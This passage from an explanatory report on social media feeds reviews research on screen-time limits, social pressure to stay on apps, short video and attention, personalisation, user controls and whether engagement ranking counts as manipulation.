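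The effect also varied widely around the average. According to the model, self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A single rule for everyone would barely help the first group and might be too weak for the second.

Allcott and colleagues' measure left out TikTok and included ordinary web browsing, which few people have in mind when they quote the result. Their sample was not representative, though adjusting it to match the American population made the estimate larger. They found similar effects among participants under 30, but no one under 18 took part. The apps have also changed a great deal since 2020. Short videos, which may be harder to put down, have spread to most platforms.

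The estimate also covers the apps as a whole, so it doesn't show how many of the 48 minutes would disappear if Facebook switched off ranking or infinite scroll.

### Screen-time tools

The time limits in this experiment probably worked better than the ones on most phones do. Nearly a quarter of participants were interested in setting limits before the experiment began, but the 89% figure came after a survey had walked people through choosing limits that matched how much they wanted to use each app. Most large platforms and phones already have similar tools, but Allcott and colleagues say people rarely use them, partly because they are buried in settings menus. The 16% fall is therefore a reasonable guide to what a well-presented tool can do for adults, but a poor guide to the effect of an option in a menu.

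A limit also has to be hard to ignore, but not so strict that people give up on it. The woman from the bus stop may delete her limit for good if it stops her from opening Instagram when her sister has sent her an address, but a limit she can lift with one tap will hardly restrain her. The experiment randomly gave people different versions of the limit. Some could extend it at once, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all.

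Making people wait before they can use an app is meant to help because temptation often fades quickly. Someone who must wait two minutes is deciding about something she will do later, so she is more likely to decide deliberately. She can still look up an address in the app if she needs it. Apple's and Google's built-in tools mostly let people override a limit immediately. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) similarly calls TikTok's tools easy to dismiss.

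People also get used to reminders. Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues (2025), in *Scrolling in the Deep*, attribute this to reminders that ignore what the person is doing, such as whether they are scrolling at midnight or in a dentist's waiting room. *I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted* reported more success with reminders about people's own goals, though the trial was small and the effect could have worn off.

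Other researchers are trying obstacles that build up slowly. In *Can't Stop* (2026), a week-long study of 104 people, one obstacle gradually covered the screen with 3,000 spots, 90% of them in the last 30 seconds. The spots were meant to make scrolling less and less pleasant until people chose to leave, without a sudden interruption that they might resent and swipe away.

All of these tools depend on people knowing they have a problem. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were partly aware of theirs, but kept underestimating how much they would use their phones. Someone who expects to spend 20 minutes on an app tonight sees no need for a 30-minute limit. Teenagers may have even less interest in such tools, because many have not yet decided how much social media they want in their lives.

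### Leaving for a few weeks

If much of people's use is time they would rather not spend, cutting that time should make them better off. Researchers have tested this by paying people to reduce their use or deactivate their accounts. Allcott and colleagues compare their own two interventions with deactivation experiments from 2020 and 2025, both of which Allcott also worked on. The 2025 experiment measured the effect of staying off Facebook or Instagram for five additional weeks.

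| Change | How long it lasted | Effect on use | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to use six apps less | 3 weeks | −56 minutes a day | +0.09 SD |
| Optional time limits | 12 weeks | −22 minutes a day | +0.04 SD |
| Deactivating Facebook | 4 weeks | No Facebook | +0.09 SD |
| Deactivating Facebook or Instagram | 5 additional weeks | None of that platform | about +0.05 SD |

People felt slightly better in every case, although the result for time limits could easily be due to chance. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations is between a quarter and two-fifths of the average effect of psychological treatments such as self-help or group training. That is a respectable gain for something so cheap, but a small one for people who gave up almost an hour a day. In the experiment with payments and limits, the gains came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, with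 no clear change in happiness or anxiety.

The effects are small partly because people who deactivate Facebook also lose things they value, such as a cousin's wedding photographs. A few weeks may also be too short to replace the app with something better. Participants inevitably knew what they had given up, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across 254 million American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, beyond anything they pay for it. On these figures, people overuse social media but are still much better off with it than without it.

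### Staying because everyone else does

Estimates of a platform's value are usually based on how much people would have to be paid to leave it while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this method can make a harmful product look valuable, because the product itself creates the disadvantage of being the only one to leave.

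In a hypothetical example, a student gets $20 worth of entertainment a month from an app but loses sleep and time worth $30 to her. If she left while her friends stayed, she would give up the entertainment and regain the sleep and time, but feeling left out would be as bad for her as losing $60. Staying therefore makes her $10 worse off than if the app did not exist, while leaving alone makes her $60 worse off. She would have to be paid at least $50 to leave, so an economist using the standard method would conclude that the app is worth $50 to her. Yet she would pay up to $10 to have everyone leave together, because then nobody would be left out.

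Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students about TikTok and Instagram in experiments where the students' answers had real financial consequences. By the standard measure, both apps made users better off. Once the researchers included the harm to people who don't use an app while others do, the overall effect was negative. Some active users would have preferred that the app did not exist, but had good reason to keep using it while others did.

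The finding applies most clearly to students, whose friends probably use the same apps and who may mind being left out more than retired people would. It is surprising that TikTok shows the pattern, because most of its videos come from strangers. The pressure there can hardly come from missing friends' posts. It may come from missing what friends are talking about, in which case replacing friends' posts with recommended videos will not remove it.

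A time limit cannot solve this problem, because it helps only people who would be better off using the app less even if others did not. Groups have to act together. Allcott and colleagues give the example of Wait Until 8th, a pledge by American parents not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. A family's pledge takes effect only when at least ten families with children in the same year at the same school have signed, so that no child is the only one without a phone.

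Social pressure and self-control problems can also reinforce each other. A student who scrolls for longer than she meant to has more to talk about and send, which gives her friends a reason to open the app, and they then form habits of their own. The model behind the 31% figure is based on each person separately, so it leaves out this effect.

### Pulling the causes apart

Ranking is the cause researchers have measured best, because companies have tested it on very large groups of users. Companies could test interfaces just as easily, but the public evidence comes mostly from trials with a few dozen volunteers, and the clearest of these is about television episodes. Neither the Netflix experiment nor the Facebook trial tested notifications. Bursztyn and colleagues measured social pressure in money, which shows that it matters to students but not how many minutes a day it accounts for.

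The 35% from TipTop and the 31% from the American experiment cannot be added together to show that platforms are responsible for two-thirds of people's time, because the same minutes can appear in both figures. For example, ranking may find someone a video that she later wishes she had not watched.

Features can also strengthen each other's effects. The table gives invented figures for the minutes a day people spend on four versions of the same app.

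| | Endless feed | Feed with pages |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by predicted engagement | 60 | 45 |
| Newest first | 40 | 35 |

Removing the ranking saves 20 minutes if the feed is endless and 10 if it is split into pages. Adding pages saves 15 minutes if the feed is ranked and 5 if it isn't. Making both changes to a ranked, endless feed saves 25 minutes, which is less than the 35 you would get by testing each change separately on that feed and adding the savings.

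Researchers have started to build their own apps to run such comparisons. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a video platform on which researchers can change the recommendations beside a video while keeping the main feed, the interface and the collection of videos the same. In a first test, 30 students used it for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. Half of them got varied recommendations for two days and then similar ones, and the other half got them in the opposite order. The type of recommendation seemed to affect both how long they watched each video and whether they went on to another. But because the students had agreed to use the platform for at least 20 minutes a day, the test could not measure whether they would have left sooner, which is the behaviour that matters most here. A platform with ordinary users would not have that problem, and could fill in all four cells of the table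 with the kind of A/B test it already runs.

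## Effects on sustained attention

In arguments about social media, "attention" can mean the time people spend looking at a screen, which platforms sell to advertisers. It can also mean how closely someone follows a video while scrolling, or how well they can concentrate on something else afterwards. In psychology, sustained attention is the ability to stay focused on one task.

The time people spend on a feed, how well they concentrate on it and how well they concentrate afterwards don't always change together. A user may watch baking videos with complete concentration for an hour and then be unable to get through a page of a report, or she may half-watch them and read perfectly well afterwards. Both visits can last an hour, so evidence that ranking lengthens visits does not show that it weakens concentration.

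Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, pointed out in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so abundant information makes attention scarce. A feed that picks a few dozen posts out of thousands could therefore save attention, which was part of Facebook's case for ranking. But every post also uses some up, and an endless feed can always show another. Simon's point is about how people divide limited attention. Finding out whether scrolling makes them less able to concentrate requires separate evidence.

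### Short video and attention in surveys

*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), a much-quoted meta-analysis, pools the results of 71 studies covering 98,299 people. People who used short video more tended to do worse on measures of cognition, with a correlation of −0.34. The figure was −0.38 for attention and −0.41 for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse.

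Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things do not rise or fall together. With a correlation of −0.38, someone whose short-video use is one standard deviation above average would be expected to have attention 0.38 standard deviations below average. The square of the correlation, about 14%, is the share of the variation in attention that goes along with short-video use.

The results on cognition come from only 14 of the 71 studies, all of them in China, as Brown (2025) points out in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*, an opinion piece for the magazine Reason. They also depend on how researchers measured use. The correlation with cognition was −0.20 for time spent watching, −0.37 for compulsive use and −0.55 for emotional attachment to the apps. Brown argues that if the videos were doing the damage, the correlation with viewing time should be stronger. Perhaps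 people with poor self-control are more likely to become compulsive scrollers. The questionnaires make this harder to rule out, because asking people whether they struggle to stop watching is close to asking whether they have poor self-control.

The weak link with time is less reassuring than it looks, however, because people often have to estimate their viewing from memory. Random errors in those estimates shrink the correlation:

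observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in people's estimates that reflects real differences in viewing. If that share is one half, a true correlation of −0.28 will appear as −0.20.

Research on young people has similar problems. *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 or under. In 88% of the studies, everything was measured at a single point in time, and none used phone logs or data from the apps. One study counted more than two hours a day as excessive and another more than seven. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low for 12 studies and very low for the other 30.

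Following the same people over time can show which change came first, although a third factor such as poor sleep could still cause both. *Algorithmic short-video music consumption and academic related functions* reports on university students who were surveyed three times. Those who consumed more music through short videos tended to have poorer attentional control later, but attentional control was also significantly linked to later use, so each may affect the other.

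Heavier users of short video may have poorer attention because distractible people choose it, and random assignment is the best way to address this possibility. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Lin and co-authors in which heavier users had poorer sustained attention in a survey, but a long-term experiment found no significant change after people used short video.

### Forgetting what one meant to do

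Laboratory experiments mostly test people within minutes of watching. In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions* (2023), Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues studied prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. They asked 60 people to judge whether strings of letters were real German words, but to press a special key instead whenever one of three colour words appeared, such as "blau" (blue). Participants did the task twice, with a ten-minute break in between.

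During the break, 15 people scrolled through their own TikTok feeds. Others scrolled through Twitter, watched a single YouTube video or rested without a screen. The TikTok group's accuracy on the colour words fell from 80% to 49%, while the other groups showed no clear change. The TikTok group judged ordinary words as well as before, so they could still do the main task but often missed the cue to do something else.

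That is a huge drop for ten minutes of videos, and huge effects in small studies often shrink when researchers repeat the study. The assignment was also only partly random, because Chiossi and colleagues put each person either in the resting group or in the group for the app they already used most. Everyone took the test before the break, so a group that was more forgetful to begin with could not explain the fall. But regular TikTok users may lose track of a task more easily than regular Twitter users after any kind of break.

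In *Context-switching in short-form videos*, Barton and Smyth (2025) looked for the feature of short videos that does the harm. They divided 45 people into three groups: one could switch between short videos as often as they liked, one had limited switching and one watched none. Prospective memory got worse with unlimited switching, which supports the idea that rapid changes of subject are responsible. It improved with limited switching, but this odd result may well be a fluke because the groups were so small.

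*The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* (Zhai, Guo and Wang, 2026) found a smaller effect in a larger experiment. The researchers had 106 Chinese students spend 40 minutes on either their usual short-video app or longer videos of their choice. Afterwards, the short-video group responded correctly to 47% of the prompts they were supposed to remember, compared with 62% in the other group. Each student saw only four prompts, so the gap averages a little over half a prompt per student.

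In a second experiment, 64 students had only one word to remember instead of two. They scored 51% after short videos and 60% after long ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a single cue can protect an intention. But their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 26 percentage points worse after short videos to 8 points better. That range includes the 15-point gap from the first experiment, so the effect may not have weakened.

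Tests of attention itself have given mixed results. In a San Diego State University study, students who browsed TikTok for five minutes before reading news articles moved their eyes across the text faster than students who started reading immediately (SDSU, 2025). The researchers interpreted this as scanning but did not test what the students remembered. Because the comparison group did nothing beforehand, any lively five-minute break might have had the same effect.

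In *Attention in the Age of Tiktok*, Sutrisno (2025) had some of 110 TikTok users spend ten minutes on their own feeds and the rest work on a jigsaw puzzle. The two groups' scores on a standard test of visual attention afterwards did not differ significantly. *Swiping Disrupts Switching* reports an experiment in which 72 students watched short videos, a documentary or nothing. Those who had watched short videos made less use of advance warnings to prepare for a change of task.

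Short videos may briefly disrupt people's ability to hold a plan in mind or prepare for the next task, but affect simple concentration less. This explanation would fit most of these results. People may just need a few minutes to settle, as they do after other interruptions. A lasting loss of concentration would be far more serious, but a test taken straight after a ten-minute break can't detect one.

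### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) describe a longer randomised trial in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*. They recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a laptop. About half, chosen at random, started straight away. The rest started two weeks later and served as a comparison group until then.

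In the five-minute attention test, participants had to press a key whenever they saw a city, which was 90% of the time, and hold back when they saw a mountain. The task is monotonous, and someone whose mind wanders will soon press the key for a mountain. In the group that blocked the internet first, the average accuracy score rose from 2.75 to 2.91, while in the waiting group it fell from 2.85 to 2.81. When the waiting group then blocked the internet, its score rose to 3.00.

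Castelo and colleagues put the overall effect at 0.23. This is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes, so it is not directly comparable with effects measured against the spread between people, such as the 0.14 SD from the X experiment. They say the gain is about as large as the decline over ten years of ageing, or a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In the first two weeks, 59% of the people assigned to block the internet improved, compared with 46% of those still waiting to start.

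Only 119 people, about a quarter of those who had signed up, kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. The main analysis included people who gave up early, so it probably underestimates the effect of a full two weeks. Other features of the trial could make the estimate too high. The attention results cover only 244 people, and those who stayed to the end started with better attention than those who dropped out. Most participants wanted to use their phones less, and they all knew whether the block was on. A good score is hard to fake, but people who expect to do better may try harder during the five-minute test.

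Participants were randomly assigned to go first or second, so the objection about distractible people largely doesn't apply to this trial. But the block also removed email, news, games and shopping, so the trial doesn't show that feeds were responsible. In the first group, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Castelo and colleagues found that none of the changes they checked, including better sleep and more time with friends, accounted for the gain in attention. They suggest that, without a constant source of distraction, people may have practised focusing on one thing. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, who cut their use of social media and web browsers, also reported better concentration. That experiment is closer to a test of social media, but the finding relies on people's own impressions.

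### Switching off personalisation

To isolate the effect of the recommender system, an experiment has to keep the phone, the app and the kind of video the same and change only how the software chooses what to show. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes a field experiment of this kind on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. For four weeks, researchers gave some participants an incentive to turn off personalisation and others an incentive to stop using Douyin.

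Cognitive ability did not change in either group. The people who had turned off personalisation used Douyin less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently, but they could have got that impression from having an extra half-hour to work in, without concentrating any better. Even people who gave up the app completely for four weeks showed no measurable change, so turning off personalisation alone was unlikely to produce one. A broad measure of cognitive ability could still miss a small change in sustained attention like the one Castelo and colleagues found.

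In a similar experiment on TikTok, *For you vs. for everyone*, participants spent a week with a less personalised feed. They opened the app less often, spent less time on it and enjoyed it less. Their self-regulation, meaning how well they kept their behaviour in line with their aims, improved. Self-regulation may help someone put the phone down and start reading, but it is not a measure of how well they read.

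Personalisation could therefore take up hours that people would have spent on concentrated work, by keeping them on the app, without weakening their ability to concentrate. For a student with an exam in the morning, losing the time may have much the same practical result as losing some of that ability. But if lost time is the whole problem, she should be able to concentrate as well as before as soon as she stops scrolling.

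### Absorption while scrolling

People who complain about their focus while scrolling often describe being too absorbed rather than distracted. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) links endless feeds to normative dissociation, an everyday state in which people are deeply absorbed and have little awareness of themselves or of what they intended to do. A good novel can have the same effect, but readers seldom mind, perhaps because they intended to read.

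The interviews in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) include many cases where people lost track of what they intended to do. One participant would open Instagram to check a message from a friend and end up scrolling for a few hours. Another said that their sense of time "goes completely blank". The first case resembles the missed colour words in the experiment by Chiossi and colleagues, except that this participant had opened the app to do the intended task. Some interviewees also said they turned to social media when they were mentally tired or wanted to avoid a demanding task, so in those cases trouble concentrating came before the scrolling.

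Viewers absorbed in a video may remember little of it. In *Brain scans shed light on how short videos impair memory*, Petrova (2026) reports an experiment in which people remembered less from fragmented short videos than from one continuous video. In *Neuroscientists shed light on the illusion of learning from short videos*, Petrova (2026) reports a second experiment that had a similar result with educational material. Both experiments tested memory of the videos themselves, so they don't show that viewers would have trouble remembering a lecture the next day.

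People also lose track of time during activities other than scrolling feeds. *Losing Track of Time on TikTok?* cites earlier research in which people overestimated short periods and underestimated long ones while playing video games, watching film clips and folding origami. But a feed's design can make the problem better or worse. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, tested changes to a TikTok feed. When people had to start each video themselves, they felt more in control and their sense of time was less distorted. Splitting the feed into pages had a weaker effect, though participants liked this change best.

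## What choice users have over what they see

People who start each video themselves may feel more in control, but software has still picked the video. A user's choice involves a catalogue of everything she could in principle see on the platform, a menu of what the app shows her, and a decision about what to do with that menu. Critics say that feeds only appear to expand choice, because the catalogue keeps growing while software determines what goes on a short menu.

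### From a million posts to 35

If a million recent posts are available to the woman from the bus stop and her feed, like X's, shows her 35, she sees about one in every 28,571. She would still see 35 if the number available doubled to two million.

The software narrows a million posts to 35, which takes almost 15 halvings of the pool. She then picks one video to watch from the 35, which takes about five more. By this measure, the software does about three-quarters of the choosing.

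This makes her sound more helpless than she is, since many of the million posts will be in languages she can't read or about places she has never been. Suppose she would be glad to see only 1% of them. That still leaves 10,000 posts, enough for 285 menus of 35 posts with no repeats. If half are about baking and half about cycling, the software could show her 35 baking posts or 35 cycling posts, and she would be happy with either. So the feed can strongly influence what she sees and still serve her well.

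Users can also find posts outside the feed by searching, visiting someone's page or opening a link from a friend. How much this matters depends on how often they do it.

### Who picks what people watch

The best figures are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's November 2025 ruling in the Meta antitrust case.

| App | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Americans' time spent on friends' content | 17% |
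| Facebook | Posts in the main feed that friends wrote themselves | under 15% |
| Instagram | Americans' time spent on friends' content | 7% |
| Instagram | Posts in the main feed that friends wrote themselves | 5% |
| TikTok | Time spent on the For You page | over 70% |

Another breakdown of Facebook's feed puts friends' posts at 25%, possibly because it includes things that friends reshared.

Users spent some of the remaining time on other accounts they follow rather than on recommendations. Software also ranks friends' posts, so users did not pick each one they saw. Reels is a clearer case because it shows only strangers' videos. Americans spend most of their Instagram time watching these videos, which software finds for them, though they choose to open the app and can swipe away.

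These shares do not show that Meta pushed friends' posts aside, since friends were also posting less. But Facebook had added a tab that collects friends' posts. According to the courtroom report *FTC v. Meta*, the judge said during the trial that the tab could let the company show fewer of these posts in the main feed, because it could tell anyone who wanted more to "just go to the tab". Someone who never opened the tab would then see fewer of her friends' posts than before Facebook added it.

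### Position, defaults and autoplay

The order of posts in a feed also affects which ones people choose to read. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of ten popular posts and asked them to pick one to three to read. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions, so differences in quality could not explain the result. A post's odds of being chosen were about 40% lower in sixth to tenth place than at the top. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 30% of people chose a post at the top, about 20% would choose it lower down.

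When the researchers asked participants how they had chosen posts, 94% mentioned the content and only 4.6% mentioned position. Position affected which posts they chose, but they rated a post as about equally relevant, trustworthy and well made wherever it appeared. The 4.6% may understate how much people notice position, because someone who starts at the top and stops after finding three good posts can truthfully say that she chose them for their content, even though she would have chosen differently if the list had started with different posts.

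Defaults, the settings that apply unless the user changes them, can have a similar effect. Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues (2025) tested this for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the Behavioural Insights Team in *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* In the experiment, 3,500 British adults signed up to a mock social network and chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". The first setting showed them 12 hateful, violent or misleading posts out of 24, and the second showed them two. When neither option was pre-ticked, 24% chose the reduced setting. Pre-ticking "All content types" lowered this to 15%, while putting examples of sensitive content on the page raised it to 29%.

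After people had looked through the feed, the researchers asked whether they wanted to change their setting. If the ticked box had led people to a setting they didn't want, they should have switched more often than the group without a ticked box. They did not, and 87% of the group without one also kept their first choice. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds?* suggests that most users have no strong preference about such settings and may prefer to skip posts or block accounts as they go. That is plausible, but the inertia that first kept people on the default could also have stopped them from switching later. They also had little at stake, because the network was made up and they would never use it again.

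Many people on real platforms never make this choice. Ofcom's *Behavioural insights discussion paper* reports that only 26% of people have ever used content controls. Among those who knew about the controls but didn't use them, 26% said they lacked the time, 14% found them too complex and 10% could not find them.

Autoplay goes further than a ticked box, because TikTok shows one video at a time and the video is already playing when the user sees it. She can watch or swipe, and the software treats either as information about what she wants. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much watching affects the feed by running automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app. An account searched for cooking, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos on the For You page. It watched the cooking videos to the end and skipped everything else within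 two seconds. It never liked a video or followed anyone. Cooking made up 44.5% of what it saw, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the share rose from 1.5% to 44.5%. In a separate check without the search, watching cooking videos was enough to fill a feed with more of them.

TikTok tells users that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". This works well for people who watch what they enjoy. But if a man who is trying to give up gambling can't look away from a video about a winning bet, his watching counts as a request for similar videos.

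### Whether recommendations narrow what people choose

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) tested whether personalised recommendations keep giving people the same kind of thing or introduce them to things they would never have found. They studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, everyone saw a list of ten recommended podcasts. Some people got podcasts chosen to suit their taste in music, and the rest got the ten most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

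Personalisation increased the number of podcasts people played by 28.9%, mainly because it persuaded more people to try one. To measure variety, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

variety = −sum of (share × ln share)

The diversity score is based on the share of a person's listening that goes to each category, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who listens to only one category scores 0, a 90 to 10 split between two categories scores 0.33, and an equal split scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average score was 11.5% lower with personalisation, which means they listened to a narrower range on average. Their listening also differed more from one person to another, by about 6% on a separate measure.

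Personalisation also changed which people listened at all, so the 11.5% is not a clean experimental result. Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on those who would have listened either way, and still found a fall of 0.07, roughly the difference between an even split and a split of 69 to 31. They compared personalisation with a popularity chart, which naturally mixes several categories, so the comparison does not show that these people would have chosen more varied podcasts if left to themselves.

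Holtz and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which recommendations kept or widened the range of items each person chose but made people's choices more alike. Both can happen at once. Suppose four people would have chosen items A, B, C and D respectively. If a recommender system leads all four to choose A and B, each person's range has doubled, but the group now chooses two items instead of four. Anyone claiming that recommendations increase variety therefore needs to specify whether they mean for each person or across the group.

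*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney and colleagues, 2017) also found that users became more alike, but in a simulation. *T-RECS* (2021) explains that each simulated user sees a list of items, has only a rough idea of how good each one would be, and picks one, paying more attention to items near the top. The system then learns from those picks and makes new lists. When it kept retraining on choices that its own lists had influenced, users became more alike than they would have with recommendations that perfectly matched their tastes, with no corresponding benefit to them.

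That comparison requires a simulation, because nobody knows a real person's true tastes exactly. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions. In the Spotify experiment, people became less alike, but the researchers fixed the recommendations at the start and never updated them. The experiment could not have detected the simulated process, so the two results are compatible.

People who choose whom to follow without a platform's suggestions may also end up with a narrow circle. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit in which some automated Twitter accounts followed the site's suggestions of whom to follow and others ignored them. The accounts that ignored the suggestions built more uniform networks. In an earlier audit, Bandy and Diakopoulos found that Twitter's algorithmic feed showed more posts from niche partisan accounts and fewer from bipartisan sources.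 Twitter's suggestions could therefore broaden whom people follow while its feed narrows what they see from day to day.

### Whether the controls work

Users who dislike their recommendations can press a button to say so. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's buttons in *Does This Button Work?*, a Mozilla Foundation study with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or did nothing. They then checked how often YouTube recommended similar videos.

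According to Mozilla, YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, compared with a button that did nothing. Removing the video from the viewing history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. One person removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Over the following months, YouTube still recommended videos about a father who drank a lava lamp and a man who swallowed a fishbone.

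Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which explains the method, acknowledges that one click doesn't necessarily mean someone never wants to see a subject again. People may also have continued watching similar videos after pressing the button, which would have given YouTube a reason to keep recommending them.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different result from tests with automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one subject, such as right-wing politics, and then repeatedly used a single control. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the subject's recommendations from the homepage. None of the controls had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

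The gap between 11% and 88% probably exists mostly because people and programs use the button differently. The automated accounts pressed it whenever the subject came up and never watched another video on that subject. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they felt like it and otherwise used YouTube as usual. The button can work for people who use it as consistently as a program does, but they have to know it exists. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% did not know about it.

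The newest audit, by Kaplan and colleagues, found something similar on TikTok, where users have to open the Share menu or hold a finger on the video to find "Not Interested". The researchers developed a way to copy one account's viewing history to others, so they could test how different actions changed the feeds of accounts with the same history. In one experiment, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that began skipping them, and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not Interested". The last figure is about the same as in a feed with no personalisation.

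The researchers then ran a longer test 15 times, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. After rejecting the subject for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again. The subject counted as having come back if these accounts saw clearly more of it than accounts that went on skipping. It came back in 11 of the 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped the videos, and in five for those that had used the button.

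Whether this is a fault depends on why the person started watching again. Someone who got bored of recipes in March may want them in May, and would be annoyed if they stayed hidden. But someone giving up gambling needs gambling videos to stay hidden even after he watches one. Watch time looks the same in both cases, so the software cannot distinguish a change of mind from a lapse. A setting that stayed on until the user turned it off would solve this. TikTok's keyword filters may come close, but the audit did not test them.

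Automated accounts also stick to one interest more consistently than people do, and platforms keep changing. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that other researchers often could not reproduce the results of such audits, which also went out of date quickly.

### Offering control without changing the feed

Offering users a control can also affect them even when it doesn't change what they see. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed participants posts from a fictional platform and offered half the participants a filter for toxic political content. Everyone saw the same posts, whatever they chose. People who were offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose it rated the posts as more hostile than did similar people who were never offered it.

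The researchers think people who ask for a filter either expect more from it and look harder for failures, or rate posts harshly to train the algorithm. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw only positive posts rated them as more hostile than people who saw a mixture did. Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a control works, because a button that does nothing could please users, and a filter that works well could disappoint the people who most wanted it.

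Letting users see what a control has done may help. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) presents a tool for designing feeds on Bluesky, a social network where people outside the company can create feeds. Ten people compared three versions of the tool. A wider range of controls did not necessarily feel like more work, and people cared more about whether they could check and fix the results. Most controls on the large platforms offer less than this. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) points out that they mainly remove content, so a user can reject betting videos more easily than she can describe what she would like instead.

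### When influence becomes manipulation

A nudge is a change in how someone presents options that predictably affects what people choose, without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers. In *'Hypernudge'* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung argued that software can nudge far more powerfully by drawing on large amounts of data about each person. It is as if the canteen rearranged its shelf for each customer, and again after she took something. Yeung doubted that telling people about hypernudging and asking for their consent was enough to make it legitimate.

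A personalised feed fits this description well, since X can build a new list of posts for a user minutes after the last. An app that learns when a patient tends to forget her pills also fits, and few people would object to it. The term describes how strong an influence can be, so showing that the influence is wrong requires a separate argument.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is wrong because the influence is hidden. They define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Persuasion gives her reasons and coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative, but she can tell when either is happening. A manipulated person thinks she is acting for her own reasons when she is partly carrying out someone else's plan.

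Feeds are only partly hidden in this sense. Most people know that apps recommend things, but they can't see the posts that the software left out, and few of Chan and colleagues' participants cited position as a reason for their choices. Feeds can also exploit weaknesses without anyone looking for them, because a model that learns from watch time will favour whatever people find hard to stop watching. Intention is the hardest part to establish. No engineer decided to show the woman at the bus stop an argument about parking, but the company chose what the feed maximises. If it learns that the feed works partly through temptation and changes nothing, it can no longer call the effect accidental.

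The philosopher Michael Klenk disagrees that manipulation has to be hidden, since a guilt trip can be both obvious and manipulative. He argues that influence is manipulative when the person exerting it doesn't care whether it gives the other person good reasons. This account fits engagement-based ranking more easily than one that requires manipulation to be hidden. X's formula adds the same number of points for a predicted reply whether or not the user has a good reason to write one.

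### Three replies

No feed can be neutral, as defenders of feeds point out, because some post has to come first and whatever comes first has an advantage. But different orderings can have different effects. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment that compared engagement-based ranking with newest-first order. Ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before an election and by nearly 80% after it. Users and companies can reasonably argue about which of these feeds is better.

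A newest-first feed also influences what users see, because accounts that post more often take up more of it. If a shoe shop posts 20 times a day and a user's sister posts once a week, the feed will contain 140 posts from the shop for each one from her sister. But the user can see that the shop is crowding out her sister and unfollow it, whereas with a ranked feed she may have to guess which of her habits caused the problem.

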